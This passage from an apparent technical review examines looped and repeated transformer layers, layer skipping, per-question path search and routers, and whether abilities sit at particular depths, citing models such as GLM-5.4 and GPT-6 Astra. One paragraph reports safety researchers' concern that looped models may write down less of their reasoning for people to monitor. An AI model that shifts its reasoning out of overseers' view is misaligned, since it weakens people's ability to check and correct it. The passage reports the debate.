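| 9B, short | 32 → 40 | 86.5% | 85.9% |
| 4B, long | 32 → 41 | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| 9B, long | 32 → 41 | 67.6% | 66.3% |

Only the difference at 0.8 billion parameters is statistically significant, and part of it came from the looped model finishing more answers rather than reasoning better. Small reasoning models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. The 0.8B twin finished 72% of its GSM8K answers, compared with 76% for the looped model. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore tried a rule that cuts off the reasoning 512 tokens before the limit, so the model always has room to answer. Without changing the model, this rule raised the twin's accuracy from 44% to 54%, more than the loop had achieved.

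With the rule applied to both models, however, the looped model still scored higher at equal computation, 57.3% to 54.8%. With three times as much fine-tuning data for both, it led by 64.1% to 60.2%. Both models then finished nearly all their GSM8K answers, so the loop must also have improved something besides how often the model finishes.

At 4 and 9 billion parameters the loop failed the first test, which ignores its cost altogether. Easy benchmarks can't explain this, because the unlooped 9B model beat the 4B model by 7.9 points on the longer set of tests. Sukthanker and Cameron estimate what a worthwhile loop should have gained by assuming that accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation per token. The 9B model uses about 2.25 times as much as the 4B model, and the loop 1.29 times as much, so the loop should be worth

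(log 1.29 / log 2.25) × 7.9 ≈ 2.5 points.

The measured effect at 4B was 0.0 ± 1.1. Two models are weak evidence for such a curve, but the estimate shows that the tests could have detected a useful gain.

They also looped the finished Qwen3-8B without any further training. GSM8K rose from 89.4% to 91.4%, just short of statistical significance, and MATH-500 rose from 76.0% to 76.6%. Qwen3-14B takes about 1.3 times as long to run as the looped 8B model but scored 80.2% on MATH-500, so it is the better choice for anyone with enough memory for it.

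Many of the candidate loops lowered perplexity only by making the model's predictions less confident. Finished reasoning models tend to be overconfident, so spreading their probabilities more evenly improves perplexity without making the models better at identifying the next token. Sukthanker and Cameron corrected for this by rescaling every candidate's confidence before comparing the candidates. A map of repeated blocks based on raw perplexity could easily highlight the layers that regulate confidence.

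The models in these results learned to use loops from at most a few billion tokens. Sukthanker and Cameron note that every successful conversion of an existing model into a looped one used tens of billions of tokens.

### Copying layers, then training them

Making a model deeper by reusing its layers predates Ng's experiments. SOLAR 10.7B, a language model from 2024, is the best-known example of depth up-scaling, its developers' name for duplicating some of a trained model's layers and then continuing training. The duplicates have their own weights, so they can diverge from the originals during training. A gain from this method therefore combines the effects of repetition, new parameters and more data.

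Other developers duplicate layers throughout training. In depth growing, they start with a shallow network, insert copies of its middle layers at intervals, and continue training after each insertion, with each copy free to change independently of the original. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared grown models of 1.7 billion parameters with an ordinary one. All of them ended with 24 separately trained layers, but the grown models needed only about 80% as much training computation as the ordinary one.

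The grown models gained much more from repetition, although they had never been trained with it. Kapl and colleagues repeated four-layer blocks on short reasoning tests, such as copying words or tracking variables ("a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b, c=?"). On a word-copying test, repeating a middle block as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy but rarely improved the ordinary model's. One extra run brought most of the improvement, two usually gave the best score, and further runs often lowered it.

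They then trained the ordinary model and the best grown one with a single repeat during the last 15% of pretraining, using math-rich data. The controls trained on the same data without a repeat.

| Model and test | No repeat | Layers 8 to 11 repeated | Layers 12 to 15 repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, GSM8K | 10.6% | 12.6% | 11.8% |
| Grown, GSM8K | 13.3% | 17.4% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary, short reasoning tests | 39.2% | 40.9% | 39.8% |
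| Grown, short reasoning tests | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.6% |

Kapl and colleagues judged layers 8 to 11 the best four-layer block overall for both models. The last row is an exception, so the best block depends partly on the test even within one model. Repeating the block also takes 28 layer runs per token instead of 24, and no control used the extra 17% in some other way.

Growing may prepare a model for repetition by making neighbouring blocks alike. A copied block starts out doing what its original does, one block further up, and traces of this similarity survive training. In the grown model, attention's contribution to the residual stream rises and falls in a cycle of four layers, the size of the copied blocks. The same cycle appears in models that repeat the same four layers, but not in the ordinary model. Running a block again in the grown model therefore resembles what the network does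 next anyway. This is a plausible explanation for why grown models gain more from repetition, but the cycle could also be a leftover of copying that doesn't affect the gains. Kapl and colleagues didn't remove the cycle to see whether the gains disappeared.

### Looping from the start

Training a model with a loop from the beginning avoids the mismatch that looping causes in frozen models. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, compares seven ways of doing this in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Looping the entire stack generally gave the best text prediction for a fixed number of parameters, while looping only the middle third gave more improvement per unit of training computation when computation was scarce. More loops helped up to a point, but the gains shrank and eventually reversed, or training became unstable.

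Repeating the whole stack of a frozen model severely damages its performance, as the 28-layer row of Chen and colleagues' results shows, but a network that loops the whole stack from the start of training can learn to make it work. So the advantage of repeating the middle layers in frozen models must depend partly on how ordinary training arranges the stack, and it isn't a fixed law about which layers of a transformer can be repeated.

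Training an unlooped model on more text can also be a better use of computation than adding a loop. Sukthanker and Cameron trained a 113-million-parameter model from scratch with a loop and reached a next-token loss of 3.289, compared with 3.308 for the same model without the loop. An unlooped model trained on more text, using the same computation as the looped model, reached 3.250.

### GLM-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra

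In November 2026, the Chinese lab Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that runs a middle block of its layers twice. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes the release in detail. Z.ai added the loop to the existing GLM-5 base model, which has 78 layers, and continued training it. The model runs its first 26 layers once, the next 28 twice and the last 24 once, so the repeated block is (26, 54) and each token takes 106 layer runs, 1.36 times as many as without the loop.

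Z.ai met the same problem as the researchers who worked with frozen models. When the second run overwrote the stream, the stream's values grew and the later layers received unfamiliar inputs. GLM-5.4 therefore has a gate that sets, for each token and each run, how much of the block's update is written into the stream. The gate serves the same purpose as Chen and colleagues' factor 1/K, except that the model learns the gate's value. The second run also reuses most of the first run's stored information about earlier tokens, which keeps memory use low.

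The best evidence for the loop comes from a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which Z.ai trained both with and without the loop. The looped version used about 10% more training computation.

| Test | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.17% | 30.42% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58% | 56.26% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33% | 47.67% |
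| MMLU-Pro | 71.65% | 75.05% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20% | 53.47% |

The gain on AIME25 is only about three more problems out of 30, but all five scores rose, and most of the gains are far larger than any from a frozen model. A 10% difference in training computation seems unlikely to explain them. The gains also suggest that size alone doesn't prevent a model from using a loop, and that the null results at 4 and 9 billion parameters came from too little training and perhaps the lack of a gate.

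The comparison still doesn't show whether the loop is the best use of the computation. The looped model's answers were between 2% and about 15% shorter. If it repeats the same share of its layers as GLM-5.4, then even with answers 15% shorter it needs about 1.36 × 0.85 = 1.16 times as many layer runs per answer as the model without the loop. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 performs comparably to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but the release contains no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4.

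Thinking Machines Lab had announced a looped model, Inkling 2 Mini, three days earlier. The lab says the model runs its middle layers three times for every token (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*).

Much less is public about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before its release in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, summarises the report, which alarmed safety researchers because a model that reasons through repeated layers may write down less of its reasoning for people to check. Reece also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who replied that the monitoring of written reasoning was becoming more fragile, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

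He also said that the computation graphs of OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, are at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026). This is compatible with the report but doesn't confirm it, because an 80-layer model that repeats 40 of its layers once is as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model. A week after the report, Raschka (2026) was still writing of "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Which layers Astra repeats, if any, is unknown, so it can't yet serve as evidence about where an ability is located.

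### Does a repeated block keep its old job?

GLM-5.4 repeats the middle of its stack, and so do most of the frozen models that gained from repetition. But training with a loop changes the weights, so the block that benefits from a second run may no longer do what it did before. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the middle block was already doing the reasoning and that Z.ai only ran it again.

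Shen, Zhao and Li (2026), in *One Model, Two Paths*, measured such a change in small models with eight layers and 134 million parameters. They took models with ordinary training, continued training them in different ways with the same total number of layer runs, and recorded the next-token loss. The loop repeated layers 2 to 5.

| Further training | Loss on the standard pass | Loss with layers 2 to 5 repeated |
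|---|---|---|
| Standard pass only | 3.638 | not reported |
| Loop only | 3.810 | 3.629 |
| Loop first, then standard pass only | 3.639 | 3.844 |

Training with the loop alone gave the repeated path about 1% lower perplexity than an ordinary model, but it raised the standard pass's perplexity by 19%. The model now needed two runs of the block, where one had been enough before. After ordinary training resumed, the standard pass recovered almost completely, but the repeated path became 23% worse than an ordinary model's standard pass.

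A skip or repeat experiment would therefore give different results on the same layers at different stages of training. Running the block a second time disrupts the model before any loop training, but after that training, leaving out the second run harms it.

Shen and colleagues trained every layer, so the repeated block may not be the only part that changed. Layers 6 and 7 may have adapted to a stream that has passed through the block twice. To tell these possibilities apart, one could train only the repeated block and freeze the rest, or move the retrained block back into the original model and test it there.

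Layers trained to repeat can sometimes still work well in the standard pass. Shen and colleagues trained both paths together and penalised the standard pass for departing from the original model's predictions. The standard pass stayed as good as an ordinary model's, and the repeated path was still about 0.8% better in perplexity. This held on text like the training data but not on Wikipedia articles, where both paths were worse than an ordinary model. Sukthanker and Cameron used a similar penalty when they added a loop to a 4B model that had already learned to reason step by step, but the model's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 51.0%, and running the block more times lowered it further.

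Even within a trained loop, the runs may do different things. In GLM-5.4, Z.ai found that the first run writes a partial update to the stream and the second writes its full update. Ekbote and colleagues gave each run a small set of its own weights in addition to the shared ones. This hardly helped with two runs but clearly helped with four or eight, so making every run perform exactly the same computation had been limiting those models.

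The frozen models are better evidence about location because nothing in them has adapted to the loop. But their gains are only a point or two, and Chen and colleagues found the largest ones on exams that draw heavily on knowledge, whereas Ng's were on mathematics and long reasoning problems. To find out whether layers 26 to 53 already did the reasoning in GLM-5, researchers would have to skip and repeat those layers in the model as it was before Z.ai's loop training, and check whether reasoning changed more than other abilities.

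## Does each question have its own best route through the layers?

Most of the experiments so far ran every question along the same altered path. If repeating a block helps with some questions and harms others, a benchmark average hides much of what rerouting can do. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) therefore searched for a separate path for each question, without changing any weights. Their follow-up paper with the same main title (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) adds a small network that predicts a path directly from the question.

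### Searching for a path

The search starts from the standard pass and edits it. Each edit either skips a block of one to four neighbouring layers or runs it up to four extra times, and a path can contain several edits. A 36-layer model has 138 such blocks, so there are 276 paths with a single skip or a single extra run. There are about 34,000 with two such edits, which is far too many to try on every question.

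Li and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the standard pass, and each branch adds one edit to the path above it. Their papers give only an outline of the algorithm, so the details below follow the version that Westerhoff and colleagues rebuilt from them. Each round has four steps:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the search moves down to the branch with the highest score, and keeps going until it reaches a path that has room for a new branch.
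2. *Expansion.* It adds a random untried edit to that path.
3. *Simulation.* The model answers the question along the new path. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
4. *Backpropagation.* The search credits the reward, and one visit, to the new path and to every path above it.

The score used for selection is

score = R/v + c √(ln V / v) − λ × (n / D)

where R is the total reward credited to a path, v is its number of visits, V is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of layer runs in the path and D is the number of layers in the model. The first term favours paths that have worked, the second favours paths the search has rarely tried, and the third penalises long paths. Westerhoff and colleagues set c to √2 and λ to 5. They also limited each path to 2√v branches, rounded up, because the search would otherwise spend its whole budget of 200 rounds on single edits.

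Here is one round in a seven-layer model. The path it produces comes from a toy example by Westerhoff and colleagues, but the other paths and all the results are invented. After four rounds, the search has tried four edits once each:

| Edit | Layer runs | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip layer 1 | 6 | wrong | −2.62 |
| Skip layer 5 | 6 | right | −1.62 |
| Repeat layer 4 | 8 | wrong | −4.05 |
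| Repeat block (2, 4) | 9 | right | −3.76 |

The root has been visited four times and already has its four branches, so the search moves down to the best one, which skips layer 5. There it adds a random edit, a repeat of block (2, 4), which makes the path 0-1-2-3-2-3-4-6. If the model answers correctly with this path, the branch that skips layer 5 has two rewards from two visits, and its score becomes −2.02. If the model answers incorrectly, the branch's score becomes −2.52, slightly below the −2.49 that skipping layer 1 would then have, even though skipping layer 1 has never worked. The length penalty is also large enough to rank a repeat that worked below a skip that failed.

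### What the searches found

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested six models on 500 questions from each of seven sets: two levels of ARC science questions and five levels of DART-Math, a collection of math problems. For more than 75% of the questions that a model already answered correctly, they found a shorter path through the layers that also gave the right answer. For more than 60% of the questions it got wrong, they found a path that gave the right answer.

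The 2026 study tested four models on only the mathematics problems. Li and colleagues found a shorter successful path for 71.9% of the questions that the standard pass solved, and for 34.0% of those it failed.

Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the work on six models, with 10,000 problems drawn from the competition set MATH and from GSM8K. Both groups compared four ways of answering. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where each figure is the share of questions that at least one path solved, counting the standard pass:

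| Study and difficulty | Standard pass | Skips only | Repeats only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, easiest | 42.3% | 67.1% | 70.3% | 92.4% |
| Li and colleagues, hardest | 8.6% | 18.7% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| Westerhoff and colleagues, easiest | 48.6% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Westerhoff and colleagues, hardest | 11.2% | 25.1% | 40.4% | 46.7% |

The two groups used different questions but found the same ranking. On all six models and at every level of difficulty, Westerhoff and colleagues found that repeating layers solved more questions than skipping them, and that the two together solved more than either alone. They also confirmed that most solved questions have a path shorter than the standard pass, except on Qwen1.5-MoE, where the share was 39% to 45%.

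The rebuilt search can repeat a block in four ways but skip it in only one, so repeats have more chances to hit on the right answer. Their advantage therefore doesn't show that adding computation is more useful than removing it. In the 2025 results, by contrast, skips alone beat repeats alone in 30 of 42 combinations of model and test, including every ARC comparison.

Harder problems seemed to need repeated layers more often. On Qwen3-8B, the share of solved questions that could be solved only by repeating layers rose by about 30 percentage points from the easiest level to the hardest. But the standard pass fails on more of the hard problems, so more of them need some edit to count as solved. This weakens the evidence that hard problems require more depth.

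### Choosing with the answer key

These figures rely on oracle selection, meaning that the search can try 200 paths and keep whichever one happens to be right. This requires knowing the right answer, so the figures are not accuracies in the usual sense. Oracle selection can show that a successful path exists, but someone with a new question and no answer key has no way to pick it.

Oracle selection also rewards luck. If each of K paths has an independent chance p of giving the right answer by accident, the chance that at least one does is

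1 − (1 − p)^K

which grows quickly with the number of paths:

| Chance per path | 5 paths | 20 paths | 100 paths | 200 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% | 98% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Similar paths often give the same answer, so real paths are not independent and chance adds less than the table suggests. It can still add a lot, especially on multiple-choice tests. In the 2025 study, the search reached 98.2% on the harder ARC questions with each of the four Llama models, whose standard passes had scored from 20.8% to 69.0%. Most ARC questions have four options, and fourteen independent random guesses would include the right one 98.2% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁴). The exact match is a coincidence, but a search with 200 tries could score that high even if the model knew almost no science.

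For a fair comparison, two methods need the same number of tries and the same access to the answers. Westerhoff and colleagues ranked the paths at each level of difficulty by how many questions they had solved, then ran the top five on new questions. They compared these paths with five samples from the unaltered model, which are five answers generated by drawing each token at random according to its probability. The standard pass solved 28% of the questions on average. At least one of the five samples was right on 37%, and at least one of the five fixed paths was right on 43%. The fixed paths were ahead on every model at every level of difficulty.

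Altered paths produce a more useful variety of answers than random sampling does, but their advantage over sampling is only 6 points, while the full search beat the standard pass by 31 to 68 points.

The same experiment gives an unexpected answer to whether each question needs its own path. A fixed list of 100 paths, chosen without looking at the new questions, contained a successful path for 71% of them. The separate searches, with 200 rounds for each question, solved about 73% on average. Tailoring the search to the question therefore found hardly anything that a general list would have missed. Different questions do respond to different paths on the list, and the remaining problem is to choose between them. (Westerhoff and colleagues didn't report what 100 random samples would solve, so the 71% has no equally generous comparison.)

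### Training a network to choose

A network that makes this choice is called a router. In *Dr.LLM*, Heakl and colleagues (2026) gave every layer a small router that uses the residual stream to choose whether to skip the layer, run it once or run it twice. They trained the routers on paths from a tree search and reported gains of up to 3.4 points while running five fewer layers per question on average. These routers can repeat only single layers, so they can't produce a path like 4-5-4-5.

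The router in the 2026 study by Li and colleagues chooses the whole path before the model starts. A separate, frozen language model first turns the question into vectors. For each layer, the router uses attention to pick out the relevant parts of the question. It then predicts whether a new segment begins at that layer, and whether to skip that segment, run it once or run it twice. Each segment has at most four layers. The router has only about 2.1 million trainable parameters and was trained on the successful paths from the search.

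Li and colleagues reported that the router's first choice raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on the easiest problems from 51.1% to 54.6%. Some other models gained much more, with Qwen2.5-3B going from 17.7% to 46.1% on the easiest problems and Qwen3-8B from 30.6% to 42.7% on the second level. Routers trained only on mathematics also raised MMLU-Pro scores in subjects from physics to history.

There is reason to doubt that such gains reflect ability. MindSkip, a comparison method that only skips layers, cut Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ASDiv's word problems from 78.4% to 9.0% but raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions from 19.5% to 40.4%. MindSkip is unlikely to have doubled the model's mathematical ability when it made the model so much worse at arithmetic, so the MMLU-Pro questions must have measured something else as well.

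Westerhoff and colleagues identified what that something was for the mathematics problems. The original prompt told the model to write only its final answer, in a box, and showed a box containing the word ANSWER as an example. The model was limited to 50 tokens. Qwen3-8B often copied the word ANSWER into the box instead of giving a number. Qwen2.5-3B usually started to reason and ran out of tokens before it wrote a box.

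They then ran the original search and router on a reconstruction of the original questions, and compared the router with a single fixed path that had done best on a separate set of validation questions. They also tried a simpler remedy, adding one solved example to the prompt: "What is 1+1?" These are the scores on the easiest level, averaged over three runs of the search:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
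|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, standard pass | 0.9% | 42.8% |
| Original prompt, router | 5.9% | 41.5% |
| Original prompt, one fixed path | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Prompt with an example, standard pass | 54.2% | 65.8% |
| Prompt with an example, router | 51.1% | 59.5% |
| Prompt with an example, one fixed path | 51.0% | 62.3% |

With the original prompt, the fixed path beat the router wherever the router gained anything. Both gained only on questions where the standard pass had produced no usable answer. Once a very short example had corrected the answer format, changing the path lowered the scores. The router's gain therefore came from correcting the format, which the example did better.

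Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE had no comparable trouble with the format, and the reproduced router didn't improve them, so the reproduction doesn't explain the gains that Li and colleagues reported for these two models.

A path that repairs the format of answers can appear to improve reasoning, even when the prompt contains an example. On the second-hardest level of Westerhoff and colleagues' own problems, one fixed path raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 16.6% to 33.4%. With the standard pass, the model gave no boxed answer to 59% of the questions because it was still reasoning when it reached the 50-token limit. The fixed path made it answer first. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, the model solved 70.6% of the questions with the standard pass.

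When the router was trained on paths from Westerhoff and colleagues' own search, it always put the standard pass first, even though the standard pass made up only 2% to 7% of those paths. Suppose ten paths solve a question and each repeats a different layer. Each of those layers runs once in nine of the ten paths. A network that learns the most common treatment of each layer will then run every layer once, even though none of the ten paths does that. In the real training data, "run once" made up 80% to 90% of the labels.

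Pushing the router to change the path more often didn't help. Westerhoff and colleagues added a penalty for predicting "run once" too often and tested it on 500 easy problems with Qwen3-8B. With the strongest penalty, the router changed the path for 36% of the problems. Compared with the standard pass, it corrected 6 wrong answers but made 43 right answers wrong.

### What do the successful paths repair?

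Westerhoff and colleagues also examined which wrong answers some path corrected. They had another language model compare each wrong answer with the right one and decide whether the two were related, for example close in value or different only in sign. Some path corrected 64% of the related answers and 41% of the unrelated ones.

This suggests that many altered paths correct answers the model had nearly got right, rather than supply reasoning it lacked. Difficulty may account for part of the gap, because the comparison pooled all five levels and easier problems probably produce both more near misses and more corrections by altered paths.

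To test how much each fix depended on its individual edits, they then took successful paths with at least two edits, undid one edit at a time, and checked whether the answer stayed right. Undoing one edit broke the fix in 45% of cases on Qwen3-32B and 67% on Qwen1.5-MoE, with the other models in between. If each path had an independent 1% chance of giving the right answer, undoing an edit would break 99% of the fixes, so related paths do share something that makes them succeed together. The true break rate may be higher, because the researchers could check only paths that the search had already tried, and the search builds more often on paths that have worked.

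Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test of whether a path has improved the answer, because one can shuffle the options without changing the question. Westerhoff and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. They scored the model by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, so the scores did not depend on generated text. The standard pass scored 42.2% before shuffling and 41.9% afterwards. The search had found successful paths for 6,866 questions that the standard pass got wrong. These paths scored 94.2% on those questions with the options in their original order but 17.7% after shuffling, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

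Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers had selected these paths for being right on the original order of the options. But the standard pass lost only 30% of its right answers when the options were shuffled. Most of the rescuing paths had evidently led the model to the correct letter without helping it work out the answer.

A router trained on this benchmark shows how that happens. It proposed the same five paths for every question: the standard pass and four that each skip four layers. On 2,800 new questions, they behaved as follows:

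| Path | Most common answer | Accuracy | Questions rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pass | A (31%) | 43.9% | – |
| Skip layers 20 to 23 | C (76%) | 13.1% | 124 |
| Skip layers 24 to 27 | F (59%) | 17.5% | 203 |
| Skip layers 28 to 31 | A (74%) | 27.2% | 117 |
| Skip layers 32 to 35 | A (31%) | 43.5% | 175 |

Without layers 20 to 23, the model answers C to three quarters of all questions and does little better than chance. It still "rescues" 124 questions, as expected, since C is sometimes the right answer. At least one of the five paths was right on 62.5% of the questions. Replacing the four skips with the fixed answers A, B, C and D gave 62.8% without changing any layers.

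### Where do the useful edits fall?

On the second-easiest mathematics problems, the 25 most successful paths for Qwen3-8B were the standard pass and paths that altered a single block. Those blocks lay at many different depths, whereas successful paths should have kept altering the same block if arithmetic were concentrated there. Each edit helped with a different set of questions, and no single edit solved clearly more questions than the standard pass except on Qwen3-32B, where format repair contributed.

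A block can dominate the successful paths merely because the search tried it first. The code that Li and colleagues released uses the same random seed for every question, so all the searches begin with the same edits. With this shared seed, the most common successful path for Qwen3-8B worked for 60.7% of the easiest questions. When Westerhoff and colleagues gave each question its own seed, the most common successful path worked for 0.9%, although the share of questions solved barely changed.

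The size of the edited blocks depends on the search too. Li and colleagues reported that 57.7% of the segments in successful paths were single layers, and took this as a sign that pretrained models favour short, local reuse. Westerhoff and colleagues found 70% to 81% with the original search, but only 21% to 46% with their own. The original search can edit several layers at once only in its first step, so it mostly builds its paths from single-layer edits.

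Successful paths are more consistent in which depths they avoid changing. In the 2025 study, nearly every path on every model kept the earliest layers. Paths on smaller models skipped mainly middle layers, while those on larger models spread their skips more widely. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that successful paths almost never skip the earliest layers. On Qwen3-8B, the best paths also left the layers around 6 and 25 unchanged.

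These depths match what Westerhoff and colleagues found before they began searching for separate paths. They tested Qwen3-8B on a six-subject subset of MMLU-Pro, once with each possible block of layers skipped and once with it repeated. Skipping or repeating a block that included layers on both sides of layer 6 made accuracy collapse. Repeating layers 18 to 22, in the middle of the model, raised accuracy slightly. Skipping a block beyond layer 25 made little difference.

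They compared this map with the predictions read from each layer. The predictions changed sharply at layer 6, and those from layers beyond 25 resembled one another. Blocks whose layers gave similar predictions were generally the ones safe to skip or repeat.

The evidence for a boundary at layer 25 is weaker than the evidence for one at layer 6. In the table above, which covers all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, skipping layers 28 to 31 lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 43.9% to 27.2%, and only the last four layers could be skipped with almost no loss of accuracy. Results on both exam questions and mathematics problems support the boundary at layer 6. But because it appears on both, it is evidence that the model as a whole is sensitive to changes there, not that any particular ability begins or ends at that layer.

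## Do different abilities depend on different depths?

The layers around layer 6 of Qwen3-8B matter for both exam questions and mathematics. Many researchers have proposed that knowledge depends on the lower layers and reasoning on the higher ones. This is hard to test because most tasks need some of both. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which compares 24 benchmarks across 16 models, therefore treats the difference between knowledge and reasoning tasks as a matter of degree.

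### The same questions, scored in different ways

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested each altered model on MMLU's exam questions. Two of their three scoring methods compare the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers, and in the third the model writes until it reaches an answer.

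When the models were scored by comparing probabilities, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. When they had to write their answers, removing middle or deeper layers also lowered accuracy substantially, even though the questions and the facts needed to answer them were the same. The first score would suggest that the ability depends mainly on the earliest layers, and the second that it depends on layers throughout the model.

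Song and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning and staying coherent over a long text require the model's full depth. But some layers may matter mainly for writing an answer that the scoring program can recognise. Layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, may be an example. Removing a single attention head from this layer lowered the score on GSM8K, which requires a written solution, by about 60 points. Westerhoff and colleagues scored MMLU-Pro by comparing the probabilities of the option letters, and they could skip layers 32 to 35 with almost no loss in performance. The two tests also differ in subject, so the comparison is only suggestive.

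The same problem affects the paper's comparison of abilities. These are its results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | Scoring | Layers whose removal did most harm | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an entry in a list | Probabilities | First few | 80 points |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | Probabilities | Early | 30 points |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Probabilities | Early, with some losses in the middle | 6 points |
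| GSM8K (written mathematics) | Written answer | Varies between the paper's own accounts | 60 points or more |

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. However, GSM8K is the only test here that requires the model to write its answer, and they describe its results inconsistently, emphasising the middle and deep layers in one passage and the early and middle ones in another. Comparing HellaSwag with MathQA is fairer because both are multiple-choice. Mathematics depends on a wider range of layers in that comparison, but the effect is small.

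*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) arrives at a similar division without altering any layers. It compares each layer's output when a model answers quickly with its output when the model reasons at length. The lower layers behave similarly in both cases and the higher ones diverge, which the paper interprets as a sign that knowledge depends on the lower layers and reasoning on the higher ones. But the higher layers are closer to the output, and the two modes produce different words, so these layers would probably diverge somewhat even if the reasoning happened elsewhere.

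### Layers that mathematics depends on

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, found much sharper differences. They skipped each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, and tested the models on GSM8K, the harder problems of MATH-500, and factual questions from TriviaQA.

Neither model could write coherently without its earliest layers. Among the later layers, layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama mattered most for mathematics, and skipping them cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA no layer stood out, and the largest loss was only 10% to 30%.

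Nepal and colleagues tested four versions of each model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Further training changed how well the models did mathematics, but the same layers were critical in all four versions and at every level of difficulty in MATH-500.

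This is good evidence of a single dissociation, but the tests differ in more than subject. The TriviaQA scoring program accepts any response that contains a right answer. A mathematical solution usually needs several correct steps, so it gives a damaged model more chances to fail.

The paper's examples suggest that the critical layers may matter more for calculation than for planning a solution. One problem was to find how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly set up the division of 120 by 0.4 but got 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama correctly set up the division of 20 by 8 but got 4 instead of 2.5.

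Shrestha and colleagues also skipped single layers, and compared the effects on mathematics, programming and summarising news articles. Skipping certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval+, but summaries remained largely stable unless the skip disrupted the model's writing in general. Since summarising also requires writing, trouble with writing can't fully explain the losses in mathematics. However, small errors matter less in a summary than in a calculation, where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

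Removing layer 23 from Qwen also caused many more unbalanced parentheses in computer code, so the layer matters for more than arithmetic. It may help with any task that needs an exact symbol in an exact place, or it may do several unrelated jobs. As with Damasceno's parietal region, testing only sums and recall would have made its role seem narrower than it is.

### Why does long reasoning fail first?

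Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, pruned Qwen3-8B by removing the layers with the lowest Block Influence. MMLU accuracy declined gradually. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that can take thousands of tokens to solve, accuracy dropped sharply after one layer was removed and was near zero once 10% were gone.

A small loss of reliability at every step would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that the removed layers did the reasoning. If each step succeeds with probability r, and a single error ruins the answer, a solution with n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step solution succeeds only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time.

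| Error rate per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 13% | under 0.01% |

Suppose removing a layer raises the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5% per step on every kind of task. Accuracy on one-step questions would barely change, but success on 500-step problems would fall from 61% to 8%. The layer would seem to matter specifically for reasoning, even though removing it affected every step equally.

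Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They removed layers one at a time from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B. Almost every layer mattered on AIME24, which is evidence against a single reasoning block. Nepal and colleagues had tested the instruction-tuned Qwen model itself on shorter problems, where layer 23 stood out. If most layers make each step slightly more reliable, removing one would have an effect that is hard to see in short solutions but large in long ones.

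Real reasoning is less fragile than the formula predicts, because a model can correct its mistakes. If it corrects half of them, an error rate of 1% per step effectively becomes 0.5%, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. Pruning can also weaken this self-correction. With one layer removed, s1.1-7B checked its work an average of 0.9 times per AIME24 problem, down from 2.2.

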